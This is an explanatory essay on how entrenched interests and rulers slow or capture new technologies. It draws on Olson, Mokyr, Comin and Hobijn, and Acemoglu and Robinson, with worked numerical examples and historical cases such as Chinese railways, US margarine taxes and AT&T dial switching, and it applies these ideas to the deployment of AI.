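# When entrenched economic interests slow or capture transformative technologies

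## Who loses from a new technology, and who decides whether it is adopted

The political economy of technological change is the study of how societies adopt new techniques, or fail to, when some of their members stand to lose. Almost every important technique has losers. Textile factories drove small domestic producers out of business during the British Industrial Revolution, and department stores took customers from German shopkeepers in the later nineteenth century. Some losers accept the result, but others use laws, courts, strikes or licences to try to change it, so the speed at which a technology spreads depends on them as well as on its merits. Artificial intelligence is now causing the same conflict, because it threatens the income of some professions, unions, publishers and technology companies and promises to raise the income of others.

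### A trade with 40 a year to lose

In an invented example, ten hand workshops together earn 100 a year. A new machine does the same work more cheaply, and once customers can use it the workshops will earn 60, which is also what their owners could earn in other work. The workshops are incumbents, meaning firms, occupations or rulers whose income or power depends on the existing way of doing things. The 40 a year they would lose is their rent, which in economics means income above what a person or firm could earn from the next best alternative. Diffusion is the spread of the machine through the firms, places and people that could use it. A barrier is a rule, tax, licence or refusal that makes the machine more expensive or illegal to use.

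The owners will find it worth spending up to 40 a year on a barrier that is certain to keep the machine out. Most real barriers are worth less. One with an even chance of failing is worth 20 a year, and one that only delays the machine by three years is worth at most 120 in total.

Suppose also that the machine would save the trade's 700 customers a total of 70 a year. Adopting it would then leave the workshops and customers together 30 a year better off. If the workshops spend the full 40 on keeping it out, they are left with 60, the same as if the machine had been adopted, and the customers keep paying the extra 70. Richard Posner's *Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* argues that the chance of a monopoly profit leads people to spend resources pursuing it, and that society loses whatever those resources could have produced elsewhere.

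The customers could in principle pay the workshops 40 a year to stand aside and still keep 30. In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (1996), the economic historian Joel Mokyr argued that such direct compensation rarely happens, because someone would have to identify the losers, measure their losses, keep them from running up those losses once they knew others would cover them, and get the winners to pay together. He allowed that welfare payments and farm support in rich countries work partly as late, rough compensation.

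How hard losers resist a new technology depends largely on whether they can adopt it themselves. Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, found comparatively few cases of machine owners fighting new machines, since an owner takes a loss on the old equipment and then buys the new. Steam power made the valuable river sites of Lancashire mill owners worth much less, but the owners resisted little because they could buy steam engines. Resistance is stronger where people cannot raise the money. Norwegian fishermen in the eighteenth century, for example, opposed a more productive method of fishing with multiple lines that only the better-off among them could afford.

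A craftsman's skill is harder to exchange than machinery because he acquires it over many years, cannot sell it, and finds a new one harder to learn as he ages. His children may do well in the factory, but that is little comfort to him. Mokyr adds that workers can also lose things that wages don't measure, such as control over their own work, a quiet workplace, and a community that empties when production moves away. As a measure of what is at stake, the 40 in the example can be too low for an older worker and too high for an owner with money to invest.

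### Why ten workshops beat seven hundred customers

People who stand to lose from a new technology may not act together to stop it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest do not necessarily organise to pursue it, even if they are all rational and self-interested. Many social scientists before the 1960s had assumed that they would. A tariff or a ban benefits everyone in the trade, including those who gave nothing towards getting it, and in a large group one person's contribution hardly alters the chance of success. A rational member of a large group therefore keeps his money and hopes that the others will pay. Olson's later dictionary entry, "Collective action" (2008), gives a numerical example. In a group of ten identical members, a member who acts alone gets a tenth of the resulting benefit, and in a group of a million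 he gets a millionth.

In the example, each workshop stands to lose 4 a year. A campaign costing 10 a year would pay for itself even if only three of them shared the bill, and with only ten owners, everyone knows who has not paid. Each customer stands to gain 0.1 a year, which is too little to justify reading up on the matter, let alone writing to a legislator. So legislators hear from the workshops, which stand to lose 40 in total, and seldom from the customers, who stand to gain 70.

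Olson supported this with counts of who had organised. Of 1,247 organisations in an index of registered American lobbies for 1946 to 1949, 825 represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than twenty members. Consumers and taxpayers, though far more numerous, had no comparable lobby. These figures are old, and they show who organises, not how often the organised side wins. Olson thought particular industries were strong on the questions that concerned them most, but that business as a whole was no stronger than organised labour or the professions.

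Large groups organise when they can offer what Mancur Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards only for those who join or penalties only for those who do not. The American Medical Association helped its members defend against malpractice suits and published a journal they needed, and many states required every practising lawyer to belong to the state bar. Established occupations can offer such incentives more easily than newcomers can. People who would profit from entering a closed trade almost never have them, and the future employees of an industry that does not yet exist cannot form an association.

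The sociologist Pamela Oliver objected to the argument from numbers, arguing that larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute, and that very large constituencies such as African Americans and women have produced much larger American movements than small ones have. Her view conflicts with Olson's less than it seems to, because Olson reasoned about the typical member, who does not take part, while a movement needs only some minimum number of people who care a great deal. A larger population is more likely to contain them. Cheaper goods seldom inspire such strong commitment, so Olson's version probably fits the customers in the example better.

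The firm that makes the machine complicates any simple story of few losers against many winners, because it too gains from adoption. Olson noted that a single large company with a political interest of its own is a group of one and will act on that interest. Ten workshops can easily prevail over 700 customers, but they may struggle against one rich manufacturer.

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson extended the argument to whole countries. Few groups form to lobby for general economic growth, because they would bear the whole cost of lobbying and receive only a small share of the gain. A group that lobbies for a transfer to itself keeps the gain and spreads the cost. Econlib's biography of Olson gives the example of steel producers who win limits on imports, which leads other industries to form their own lobbies. Even small groups take time to organise, so the longer a country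 remains stable, the more of these "distributional coalitions" it collects. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) links them to technology, arguing that bargaining among so many groups slows every decision and that many of the groups have an interest in leaving things alone. Olson expected fast growth where war or dictatorship had destroyed the coalitions, as in Germany, Japan and Italy after 1945, and slow growth in long-stable Britain.

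Olson tested his theory that interest groups accumulate in stable societies and slow growth by comparing American states, counting the age of the former Confederate states from the end of the Civil War. Older states had more union members and grew more slowly. Heckelman (2007), in *Explaining the Rain*, reviewed more than fifty later works and judged the theory "generally but certainly not universally supported". But he noted that only a handful of studies tested whether groups accumulate over time, and that many linked stability directly to growth with little attention to the groups themselves. This is thin support for the claim that organised groups delay new machines, and studies that measure lobbying and diffusion directly test it better.

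### Who decides

Olson explains who turns up to fight. Mokyr, who regarded his own account as close to Olson's, asked where the fight takes place. He treats adoption as a yes-or-no choice and distinguishes three ways of making it. Under the market rule, firms adopt whatever pays. Under the second rule an authorised person or body decides, which can mean a parliament, a panel of experts, a court, a dictator or even a violent mob. Under the third, people vote, as in a referendum. Real societies mix them, and Mokyr writes the mixture as

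G = αM + βD + (1 − α − β)V

where M, D and V stand for the answers that the market, the authorised decider and the voters would give, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weights α and β are each between 0 and 1 and add up to no more than 1. One can read them as probabilities, or as the shares of cases that end up in each arena. A pure market economy has α equal to 1. (Mokyr's own symbols for the three rules are GM, GD and GV.)

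The three rules can lead to different decisions about the same technology because they count people differently. A market weights preferences by spending, and a referendum gives each voter one vote, so a poor majority can vote down a technology that richer households would have bought.

Suppose customers would buy the workshops' machine and voters would approve it, but a licensing board on which the workshops have friends would refuse it. Then M and V are 1, D is 0, and the formula reduces to 1 − β. With β at 0.1, the machine has a 90 per cent chance of adoption. If the workshops persuade the legislature to send most such cases to the board, so that β rises to 0.6, the chance falls to 40 per cent, though nobody has changed their mind about the machine. That 50-point drop is worth half of 40, or 20 a year, to the workshops. Losers therefore have good reason to fight over who decides, and then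 to fight over the machine itself before whichever body has the decision. The German shopkeepers fought over who decides when they took their quarrel with the department stores out of the shops and into politics, and persuaded the major German states to put a special tax on large stores.

Supporters of a technique, too, choose who decides whether it is adopted. Early in the twentieth century, the US Navy resisted a better method of aiming guns at sea until the officer promoting it bypassed his superiors and went to President Roosevelt.

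It is difficult to show from history that the rule for deciding on a technology itself affected whether it was adopted. Mokyr's most suggestive case is the fluoridation of drinking water in the United States, which began in 1945 and by 1992 reached 62 per cent of people on public supplies. Coverage was generally lower in western states, where voters decided by referendum instead of leaving the choice to elected representatives. It was 16 per cent in California and 2 per cent in Nevada. However, Mokyr also attributes the low figures to mistrust of big government, and mistrustful voters might have refused fluoridation under any rule.

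### Why a market cannot register a no

Mokyr attributes the retreat from pure markets partly to a limitation of markets that is unrelated to rents. Markets register how much people want a product but not how much they oppose it, which Mokyr describes as truncating preferences at zero. A buyer who dislikes a new product can only decline it, which has the same effect as indifference and does not stop the neighbours from buying it. Anyone who objects to what other people do with a technology therefore has to go to a legislature, a court or a ballot box, whether they are a workshop owner protecting his business or a villager downwind of a new chimney.

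An appeal to a regulator is poor evidence of selfish motives. In *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, Mokyr (1992) wrote that the opponents of innovation included both vested interests and intellectuals who object to new technology on principle. Consumers also want a regulator because they cannot judge a new product for themselves, and they remember the harm done by asbestos and by thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects.

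Mokyr concedes that some resistance is useful. After the First World War, American aircraft makers changed their designs so rapidly that they probably delayed a standard, mass-produced plane that would have made flying cheaper. Care before adoption also makes sense because society cannot easily unlearn a technique it comes to regret. Opponents of a new technology sometimes want a different new one rather than the old one. Nor does Mokyr think that a higher α always brings more innovation, because firms left to themselves may pass up a technique that needs very large investment or agreement among many of them. But he considers the harm from disasters like thalidomide small beside the benefits of medical progress, and complains that one such affair led to restrictions that slowed the development of new drugs.

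The same barrier can serve a legitimate purpose and block new technology. Craft guilds, for example, wrote detailed production rules to protect the reputation of their goods, but over time those rules kept their methods from changing. It helps to ask who would be harmed if the barrier were removed, and whether any evidence would persuade its defenders to relax it.

### Four responses, and two things to capture

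An incumbent can respond to a new technology in four ways. Blocking means keeping the technology out of use in some place or trade. Delay means slowing its spread without stopping it. Co-option means taking ownership or control of it and steering it to suit the old business. Acceleration means helping it spread faster than it otherwise would, as an electricity company might do with electric cars.

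People use the word "capture" for two separate things. If the ten workshops buy the patent on the machine, they have captured a technology, and they alone decide how fast to sell it and to whom. If they get the licensing board to rule in their interest, they have captured a regulator, and the board's rulings bind everyone, including rivals who own better machines. Capturing a technology is co-option, while capturing a regulator can serve any of the four responses. Builders of a new technology can also capture a regulator once they have rents of their own to protect.

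### Developing a model and deploying it

Adopting frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, involves two separate decisions. Developing a model means training it, using data, chips and electricity, to do many kinds of work. Deploying it means using it in a particular trade, for example to read scans in a clinic or draft contracts in a law firm. The workshops' machine does one job, so keeping it out of the trade would remove most of the reason to build it. A general-purpose model has customers in many trades, so if a medical board keeps it out of the consulting room, its developer loses one market but can still train a successor with money from programmers and banks. By contrast, a limit on training or a shortage of chips affects every trade at once.

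Mokyr's weights also differ between training a model and deploying it. Companies and their investors have so far made most of the decisions about training, so α is high there. In medicine or law, a board or a licensed practitioner often has to agree before a model can do the work, so β is high for deployment. The losers differ too. Radiologists and translators lose income when a model is deployed in their field, whereas the firm with the most to lose from a newly trained model may be one that sells an older model.

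## How producers of an old technology obtain rules against a new one

The ten workshops have a reason to want a barrier, but legislators have to pass it, and doing so may lose them votes or lead to trouble with the courts. Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, modelled this bargain between producers and legislators, then looked for evidence of it in two centuries of data on the spread of machines. They wrote that economists previously had only anecdotes to show that lobbies slow new technology.

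### The price of a barrier

In the model, a manufacturer can build its product around a part from an old producer or a part from a new one. With x old parts it makes x^α units of output, and with x new parts it makes d·x^α. The number α (no relation to the α in Mokyr's formula) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly extra parts lose their usefulness. The quality advantage d measures how much better the new part is, so that at d = 1.3 the same number of parts yields 30 per cent more output. A barrier adds a regulatory cost, τ, to the making of every new part. The manufacturer picks the new part if

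d × (price of old part ÷ price of new part)^α > 1

The model has three periods. In period 1, the new part does not exist yet, and the old producer can offer the legislator money for a rule that takes effect in period 2. In period 2, the new part arrives and costs as much to make as the old one, before any τ. By period 3, the new part's maker has learned to make it cheaply.

Suppose α = 0.5, τ = 1, and each part costs 1 to make at first, with the new part's cost later falling to 0.5. The rule then raises the cost of the new part to 2 in period 2 and 1.5 in period 3. If both makers cut their prices to cost, the manufacturer chooses the new part in period 2 only if d is at least √2 (about 1.41), and in period 3 only if d is above √1.5 (about 1.22). The manufacturer therefore chooses a part with d = 1.5 in period 2 with or without the rule, so the old producer has no reason to pay for it. With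 the rule, the manufacturer rejects a part with d = 1.3 in period 2 but chooses it in period 3. Comin and Hobijn left out parts too weak to be chosen even in period 3, reasoning that political barriers do not in practice keep a technology out forever.

At d = 1.3, the old producer can charge up to 2 ÷ 1.3², or about 1.18, in period 2 without the manufacturer switching. It earns 0.18 on each part and sells about 0.18 parts, for a profit of about 0.033, compared with 0.0625 in period 1, when it was alone in the market and charged 2. It would pay at most 0.033 for the rule, because without the rule it sells nothing in period 2, and it loses the market in period 3 either way. This maximum is much lower for a better newcomer, at about 0.005 when d = 1.4.

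The legislator has a price too. Suppose that holding office is worth b in each period, that passing the rule leaves a chance q of staying in office afterwards, and that S is the trouble of getting the rule past the courts and other institutions. Refusing the old producer brings 3b over the three periods. Accepting brings b now, 2b multiplied by q later, and the payment C, less S. The legislator accepts if

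C ≥ 2b(1 − q) + S

With b = 0.1, S = 0.01 and a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next election, the legislator's price is 0.03, which the old producer can just afford. If angry voters cut that chance to 80 per cent, the price rises to 0.05, which is more than the old producer can pay. A dictator who faces no election charges only S, or 0.01. The old producer therefore gets the rule only if the newcomer is no more than moderately better and the legislator's price is low.

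The new technology's producer takes no part in the bargain because it does not exist in period 1. In the example it would earn about 0.10 in period 2 without the rule, three times what the old producer stands to keep, so it could have outbid its rival had it been there. Both could gain if the new producer paid the old one not to seek the rule, but Comin and Hobijn thought such a contract would be hard to enforce, which adds to the obstacles Mokyr saw in compensating losers. Assuming an absent newcomer makes sense for a machine that nobody has yet built, but it fits AI poorly because the companies that make the leading models are already large enough to hire lobbyists.

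### Inferring lobbying from two centuries of machines

No records of nineteenth-century lobbying cover many countries, so Comin and Hobijn had to infer it. If their model is right, institutions that make barriers easy to erect should slow technologies that are only a little better than their predecessors but have no effect on those that are far better. They tested this prediction with data on the use of 20 technologies in 23 countries, all rich today, between 1788 and 2001.

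Comin and Hobijn sorted the technologies by how far each had outdone its predecessor within about thirty years of its invention. The Bessemer converter made five tons of steel in half an hour, while the older crucible method took two weeks to make 50 pounds. The telegraph cut the time to send a page of text between Chicago and New York from ten days to five minutes. Comin and Hobijn put both in the group without a close predecessor, along with newspapers, personal computers, industrial robots and passenger railways. They put steamships in the other group because by 1893 these were only 20 per cent faster than the best sailing ships. They classified freight railways differently from country to country, since railways were a modest improvement on canals but an enormous one on carts.

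Some of these classifications are debatable. The telephone counts as a close rival of the telegraph because it was about three times as fast on average across three office tasks. That comparison leaves out conversation between private homes, which the telegraph never offered.

An alternative sorting also took into account whether the old technology needed heavy investment. If it did, it had few producers, each with a large rent to defend, and Olson's argument about small groups applies. Canals and shipyards needed heavy investment, but newspapers did not, since the *Daily Herald* started in Britain in 1912 with £300. This sorting removes radio, television and ring spindles from the group of close rivals, and the results are much the same.

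The statistical test takes the form

use = technology-and-year effect + controls + a·R + c·(I × R)

where R is an institution, such as the degree of democracy, and I is 1 for a technology with a close predecessor and 0 otherwise. The technology-and-year effect removes whatever made a given machine spread slowly everywhere. The controls are income per head, schooling and electricity production. The number a picks up any general connection between the institution and technology, and c shows how much stronger or weaker that connection is where an old producer had something to defend. Comin and Hobijn attribute c to lobbying.

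They used four institutions. The table gives the predicted effect of each on close rivals and what happened to the result under two stricter tests.

| Institution | Measure | Predicted effect on close rivals | Errors clustered by country | Only changes within a country count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Index of political openness | Faster spread | Holds | Falls by more than half, no longer significant |
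| Military rule | Yes or no | Slower spread | Holds | Falls by more than half, no longer significant |
| Legislature with a free hand | 0 (none exists) to 3 (can tax and override vetoes) | Slower spread | Borderline | Holds at about the same size |
| Effective courts | 0 to 10, averaged over 1980–1983 | Faster spread | No longer significant | Impossible to test, because the score never changes |

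With institutions measured five years before the outcome, all four results in the main test had the predicted sign. Military rule, for example, lowered the measure of use by 1.19 more for close rivals than for other technologies. Most of the measures are logarithms, for which a drop of 1.19 means about 70 per cent less use. Comin and Hobijn attribute about half of the variation in the spread of close rivals to lobbying, because the dispersion they traced to the four institutions was 0.46, compared with a total of 0.9 after removing technology-and-year effects. The estimate excludes technologies without a close predecessor and assumes that lobbying causes the whole difference between the two groups.

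Stricter tests weaken some of these results. When Comin and Hobijn used clustering to account for the similarity of observations from the same country, the result for courts was no longer statistically significant. They then allowed each country its own average level in each group of technologies, so that only changes within a country over time counted. This cut the effects of democracy and military rule by more than half, and under the alternative sorting the two effects were significant only at the 7 per cent level. Much of the evidence about political regimes therefore comes from comparing different countries, which differ in many ways besides their regimes.

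Bad government could produce the same difference between the two groups without any lobby. In the model, anything that raises the cost of the new part works like τ, so scarce credit, a shortage of imported components or fear of confiscation would keep out a machine that is slightly better than the old one but not one that is a hundred times better. Comin and Hobijn answered part of this objection by letting income, schooling and electricity supply affect the two groups differently, and every result except the one for courts held. They also pointed out that a strong legislature is normally a sign of good government, so bad government cannot easily explain why strong legislatures slowed close rivals.

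The legislature result is the most robust of the four, but it fits Comin and Hobijn's own historical cases badly. Imperial China had no national legislature for most of the nineteenth century, so it would score 0, which in their scheme should make barriers hard to obtain. The data also provide almost no evidence about workers, because industrial robots are the only labour-saving technology they count among the 20, and they placed robots in the group without a close predecessor.

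### Railways in China, telephones in Japan

In the second half of the nineteenth century, China had an autocratic government and a working system of water transport. Junk owners stood to lose from railways, as did officials who profited from shipping the rice tribute, a tax paid in grain. They and their allies blew up bridges, withheld permits or granted them only for poor ground, and made builders use Chinese materials. By 1899 China had 829 kilometres of railway. Spain, with about one-nineteenth of the area, had 13 times as much and had reached China's total 45 years earlier.

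Comin and Hobijn argue that neither autocracy nor canals alone explains China's slow adoption of railways. They compare China with Spain, Portugal and Japan, which had similarly undemocratic governments for part of the period but, they say, no navigable rivers. No canal interest fought the railways there, and governments helped the builders with duty-free imports, cheap land or, in Japan, a guaranteed return of 8 per cent for some companies. Belgium, which was more democratic, built railways quickly despite having many canals, and so did Switzerland, which was democratic and had few. Of these countries, only China had both a close rival to the railways and a government that was cheap to lobby.

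The comparison simplifies. Boats carried goods on the Douro and the Tagus in Portugal long before the railways. Many Chinese officials also feared that foreigners would own the lines, a fear that no Spanish canal owner could have caused. Rulers' fear for their own power, which was unrelated to payments from junk owners, may also have mattered.

Japan had just caught up with France in telephones per head when the military took control of the government in 1932. It fell behind under military rule, which lasted until 1945, and did not catch up again until 1960. Telegram use peaked in France around 1920 but did not fall in Japan during the 1930s. Comin and Hobijn attribute the delay to limits on foreign investment, for which Japanese equipment makers had lobbied. But these firms were not telegraph producers defending the telegraph. They made telephone equipment themselves, with technology from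 foreign partners such as Western Electric, and wanted protection from foreign suppliers. A war economy would also have left fewer telephones for households.

The Japanese cotton and cement industries fit the model better. Under the Major Industries Control Law the government could limit output in any industry it listed, and older producers pressed to have their industries listed. In cotton spinning, spindles installed from late 1932 had to stand idle for longer than older ones, and the newest faced the heaviest limits. In 1932 the cement cartel raised the share of capacity that its members had to leave idle to 55 per cent. Two companies with more modern plants, Onada and Oita, left the cartel to expand, but in December 1934 the minister made them obey its limits. Mokyr found few cases of machine owners fighting new machines, because owners can usually buy the new ones, but in Japan owners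 who had not yet bought them could get the state to make buying them less profitable.

### A barrier with a price per pound

The American taxes on margarine set τ in cents per pound. In most of these cases τ can't be measured, because nobody can say how much a refused permit added to the cost of a railway. A French chemist, Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès, invented margarine in 1869 as a cheap substitute for butter, and by the 1880s American meat packers were making it from beef fat. In 1886 Congress taxed it at 2 cents a pound and required annual licences costing $600 for manufacturers, $480 for wholesalers and $48 for retailers. In 1902 it raised the tax to 10 cents on margarine coloured yellow and cut it to a quarter of a cent on white margarine. Butter sold for less than 30 cents a pound at the time. Annual consumption of margarine fell from about 120 million pounds to about 48 million.

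Some of this had a legitimate purpose, since shopkeepers did sell margarine as butter and customers could not easily tell the difference. A labelling rule would have dealt with that, but the tax also fell on buyers who knew what they were buying. Dairies were allowed to colour their butter in winter, when it came out pale. Households that wanted yellow margarine bought it white and kneaded in the dye at home.

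Margarine doesn't fit the model, because the dairy farmers beat the meat packers. The packers were few, rich and already in business when Congress passed the first tax, so on Olson's reasoning and in the worked example they should have been hard to beat. Dairy farmers were numerous and individually small, but they lived in almost every state and voted, so a congressman who taxed margarine could expect their support at the next election. In the model, elections discourage barriers because voters punish the politicians who pass them. But when the threatened group is itself a large body of voters, passing the barrier can raise a politician's chance of staying in office. The Supreme Court upheld the ten-cent tax in 1904.

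The taxes lasted 64 years, until 1950, and delayed margarine without blocking it. By then manufacturers had switched from beef fat to cottonseed and soybean oil, so margarine had gained a constituency among the farmers who grew those crops. Margarine had also improved a good deal, so a higher d may have contributed to the repeal along with the farmers' votes.

### Slow without an enemy

A new technology can spread slowly at first without anyone opposing it, so a slow start alone is not evidence of lobbying. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, with few users at first, then rapid growth, then a levelling-off. Comin and Mestieri's *Technology Diffusion* (2014) surveys explanations of the slow start that don't involve opponents. Firms may not know about the technology, because they learn of it only from existing users. Its costs and returns may differ between firms, so some are better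 off waiting. Cautious buyers may wait until the technology becomes respectable, or until a few early users have settled on one version that they can copy.

Electric motors first drove factory machines in the early 1880s, yet by 1900 they supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) gives steam's share as about 80 per cent around that date, and electric motors' share as about 78 per cent by 1929. A steam factory had one large engine turning a long shaft, with belts running from the shaft to each machine, and the building had to suit the shaft. The economic historian Paul David argued that owners had little to gain from scrapping serviceable plants of this kind. Many replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, which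 saved little.

The gain from electric power came in the 1920s, when factories gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the floor to suit the work. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) traced a jump in American manufacturing productivity growth to this change. Growth rose to more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, after a pause of some three decades. The pause can be explained without a steam-engine lobby, because the owners who delayed would themselves have profited from changing sooner if the change had cost less.

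AT&T is an even cleaner test, because it owned the old technology, made the new one itself, and had the money to install it. Its operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) asked why the switch from manual to mechanical exchanges took about ninety years.

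Part of their answer is that operators did much more than connect calls. They timed calls, wrote billing tickets, found numbers and helped callers in difficulty. Replacing them meant new handsets, directories, accounting, emergency services and sometimes buildings. Telephone numbers began with the name of an exchange, which nobody could dial until engineers put letters on the dial beside the digits. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, a firm saves money when linked tasks use the same kind of technology. Suppose a machine saves 0.1 on each of two linked tasks, and doing both the same way, by hand or by machine, saves 0.15. If the cost before savings is 1, doing both by hand costs 0.85, automating one costs 0.9, and automating both costs 0.65. The firm then has to change everything or nothing, and changing everything needs a large investment.

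Scale explains most of the rest. A network of 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, so manual switching became very costly in big cities but stayed cheap in small towns. By 1940 automatic switching had reached 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the data, 31 per cent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 per cent of the smaller ones. In the lobbying model, automatic switching had a large d in Chicago and a d below 1 on Catalina.

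Feigenbaum and Gross argue against the idea that AT&T was slow to adopt dial service because it was a regulated monopoly with no competitors. They point out that regulators let it earn a return on its equipment, which encouraged capital spending, and that Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, were just as slow. Britain closed its last manual exchange in 1976 and Australia in 1991. Operators' unions did argue against AT&T's executives before Congress, and state regulators had to approve price changes. But AT&T had decided on dial service by the late 1910s, and the order in which cities got it closely follows their size, which is hard to reconcile with a delay imposed by unions.

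The cases of electric motors and telephone switches somewhat weaken the estimate that lobbies account for half the variation. They do not refute it, because Comin and Hobijn were explaining differences between countries, and the technology-and-year effects already remove delays common to every country. For a single technology in a single country, better evidence of a lobby would be a rule with a date, a group that asked for it, and a rise in use after its repeal. The electric motor case has none of these. The margarine case has the first two, and the collapse in consumption after 1902 is nearly as good as the third.

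### Which AI products can get past a barrier

An AI product's d depends on what its user would otherwise have. For a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer and asks an AI about an eviction notice, the alternative is no advice, so d is very large. A bank with its own legal department already has competent lawyers, and an AI draft that they must still check may be only moderately better. In the model, use by such tenants should spread whatever the rules, while rules could delay use by banks for years. A ban on AI legal advice would then be most effective among users who can already pay for a lawyer, for whom the benefit of AI is least obvious.

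Large advantages are also more likely where someone can check the answer quickly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In the paper's own tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers by frontier AI agents. Software that must pass a set of tests is easy to verify, whereas errors in long professional judgements may take years to appear. The occupations that would gain most from a barrier may therefore also be the ones where it would work.

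A new product with a large d can still lose, because lawmakers can also raise τ. With α = 0.5 and an old cost of 1, the new product wins if d exceeds the square root of its own cost plus τ. At a cost of 1 and a τ of 8, it must be more than three times as good. If the barrier is a rule that a licensed person must check each answer, τ is the price of that person's time, and cheaper AI does not reduce it. With a τ of 4, even a free AI model would have to be more than twice as good as the old service. An outright ban sets τ so high that people who obey it won't use the new product, however good it is. Kapoor and colleagues cite self-driving cars, which meet resistance although they are safer than human drivers.

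Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast it affects society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on the improvement itself. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligent AI to remove every obstacle and with people who treat existing professions and organisations as fixed and want to fit the technology to them. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they would next ask how to make the trials faster. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in high-stakes work the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons.

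The history of motors and switchboards supports the view that organisations adapt slowly to new technology, but it is less clear that AI will take as long. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to benefit from motors, whereas a firm can use an AI model through computers it already owns. Feigenbaum and Gross note that AI spread fairly quickly in narrow uses such as detecting fraud and recommending products. It has been slower in drug discovery, which most resembles AT&T's case because a better prediction is of little use until the firm changes the steps before and after it.

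Kapoor and colleagues list obstacles that include regulation, professional norms, inertia and political pushback. Inertia fades as firms learn and as those that reorganise first put pressure on their competitors, but a law binds those firms too and lasts until it is repealed. Slow reorganisation also gives old producers more time to ask for a rule. If a hospital needs five years to rebuild its records around an AI system, the people who would lose from the change have five years to lobby, while few patients would notice if the system went away.

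## Why rulers sometimes block technologies that would enrich their countries

In the bargain Comin and Hobijn describe, the legislator has no opinion of the new technology and puts up barriers to it for whoever pays enough. Other rulers want barriers to protect their own power, and *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argued that they are the greater obstacle. People who lose income but have no political power cannot block a technology, as the Luddites found when machines took their weaving work. People who have power and expect to keep it can let the technology in and tax what it earns. The people with both the power and a reason to block it are those who would lose that power if it spread.

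### A ruler who owns the old factory

A numerical example illustrates their model. Suppose a ruler owns the country's only factory, which earns him 25, and collects 100 in other taxes while he holds office. A rival has a machine three times as productive. The ruler can pay to keep the machine out, or he can let it in, lose his factory's business and collect 37.5 in taxes from the rival.

If the ruler's position is safe either way, he admits the machine, because he gets 137.5 with it and 125 without it. But if the machine would make the rival rich enough to cut the ruler's chance of staying in office from 100 to 80 per cent, admitting it is worth only 110 to him on average, and he will spend up to 15 to keep it out.

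The model supports only a weaker version of the verbal argument. If the machine were only one and a half times as productive, the tax would bring in 18.75, less than the 25 from the factory, so even a ruler whose power was secure would block it if blocking cost him less than 6.25. In this example, a secure ruler gains from admitting the machine only if it is more than twice as productive. Rulers who would lose income can therefore block modest improvements even when their power is not at risk.

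### Why the half-secure ruler blocks

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models an innovation that benefits every citizen. The ruler takes a share of the gain in tax, so he would block the innovation only if he feared losing power. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect, by analogy with the economist Kenneth Arrow's replacement effect, in which a firm innovates less because the new product would displace its own profits.

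In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the ruler decides each period whether to allow an innovation that multiplies output by g (α in their notation). The citizens then learn what it would cost to replace him and decide whether to do it. A new ruler always innovates, and a deposed ruler gets nothing. The citizens would gain enough to compensate the old ruler, but no promise to keep paying him would be credible, because he could not enforce it after losing power.

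The cost of replacing the ruler is partly random, and it can be negative if he is so bad that removing him is a gain in itself. His advantage as the incumbent is μ. If he allows the innovation, the cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between μ − ½ and μ + ½. If he blocks it, the range is γμ − ½ to γμ + ½, where γ is at least 1. A higher γ means that the innovation destroys more of his advantage.

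Citizens remove a ruler who has innovated only if the cost is below zero. They remove one who has refused if the cost is below g − 1, because his successor will bring in the innovation. The ruler's chance of surviving is therefore ½ + μ if he allows it and ½ + γμ − (g − 1) if he refuses, with neither able to go below 0 or above 1. He allows it if

g × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (g − 1)

The left side includes g because holding office is worth more in a richer country. The table uses g = 1.1 and γ = 2, so the innovation raises output by 10 per cent and halves the ruler's advantage.

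| Ruler's position | If he allows it: chance of survival, and that chance × 1.1 | If he refuses: chance of survival | Choice | Where Acemoglu and Robinson place countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly contested (μ = 0) | 50%, worth 0.55 | 40% | Allows | United States |
| Partly secure (μ = 0.25) | 75%, worth 0.825 | 90% | Blocks | Russia before the Crimean War, Habsburg Empire before 1848 |
| Secure (μ = 0.5) | 100%, worth 1.10 | 100% | Allows | Britain, and Germany from the 1850s |

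The relationship is non-monotonic: rulers with little security accept the innovation, those with moderate security block it, and those with high security accept it again. A strongly contested ruler has no advantage to protect and would lose votes or followers by withholding the gain. A very secure ruler keeps office either way, so he accepts the innovation for the extra tax revenue. With these numbers, rulers block when μ is between about 0.17 and 0.41.

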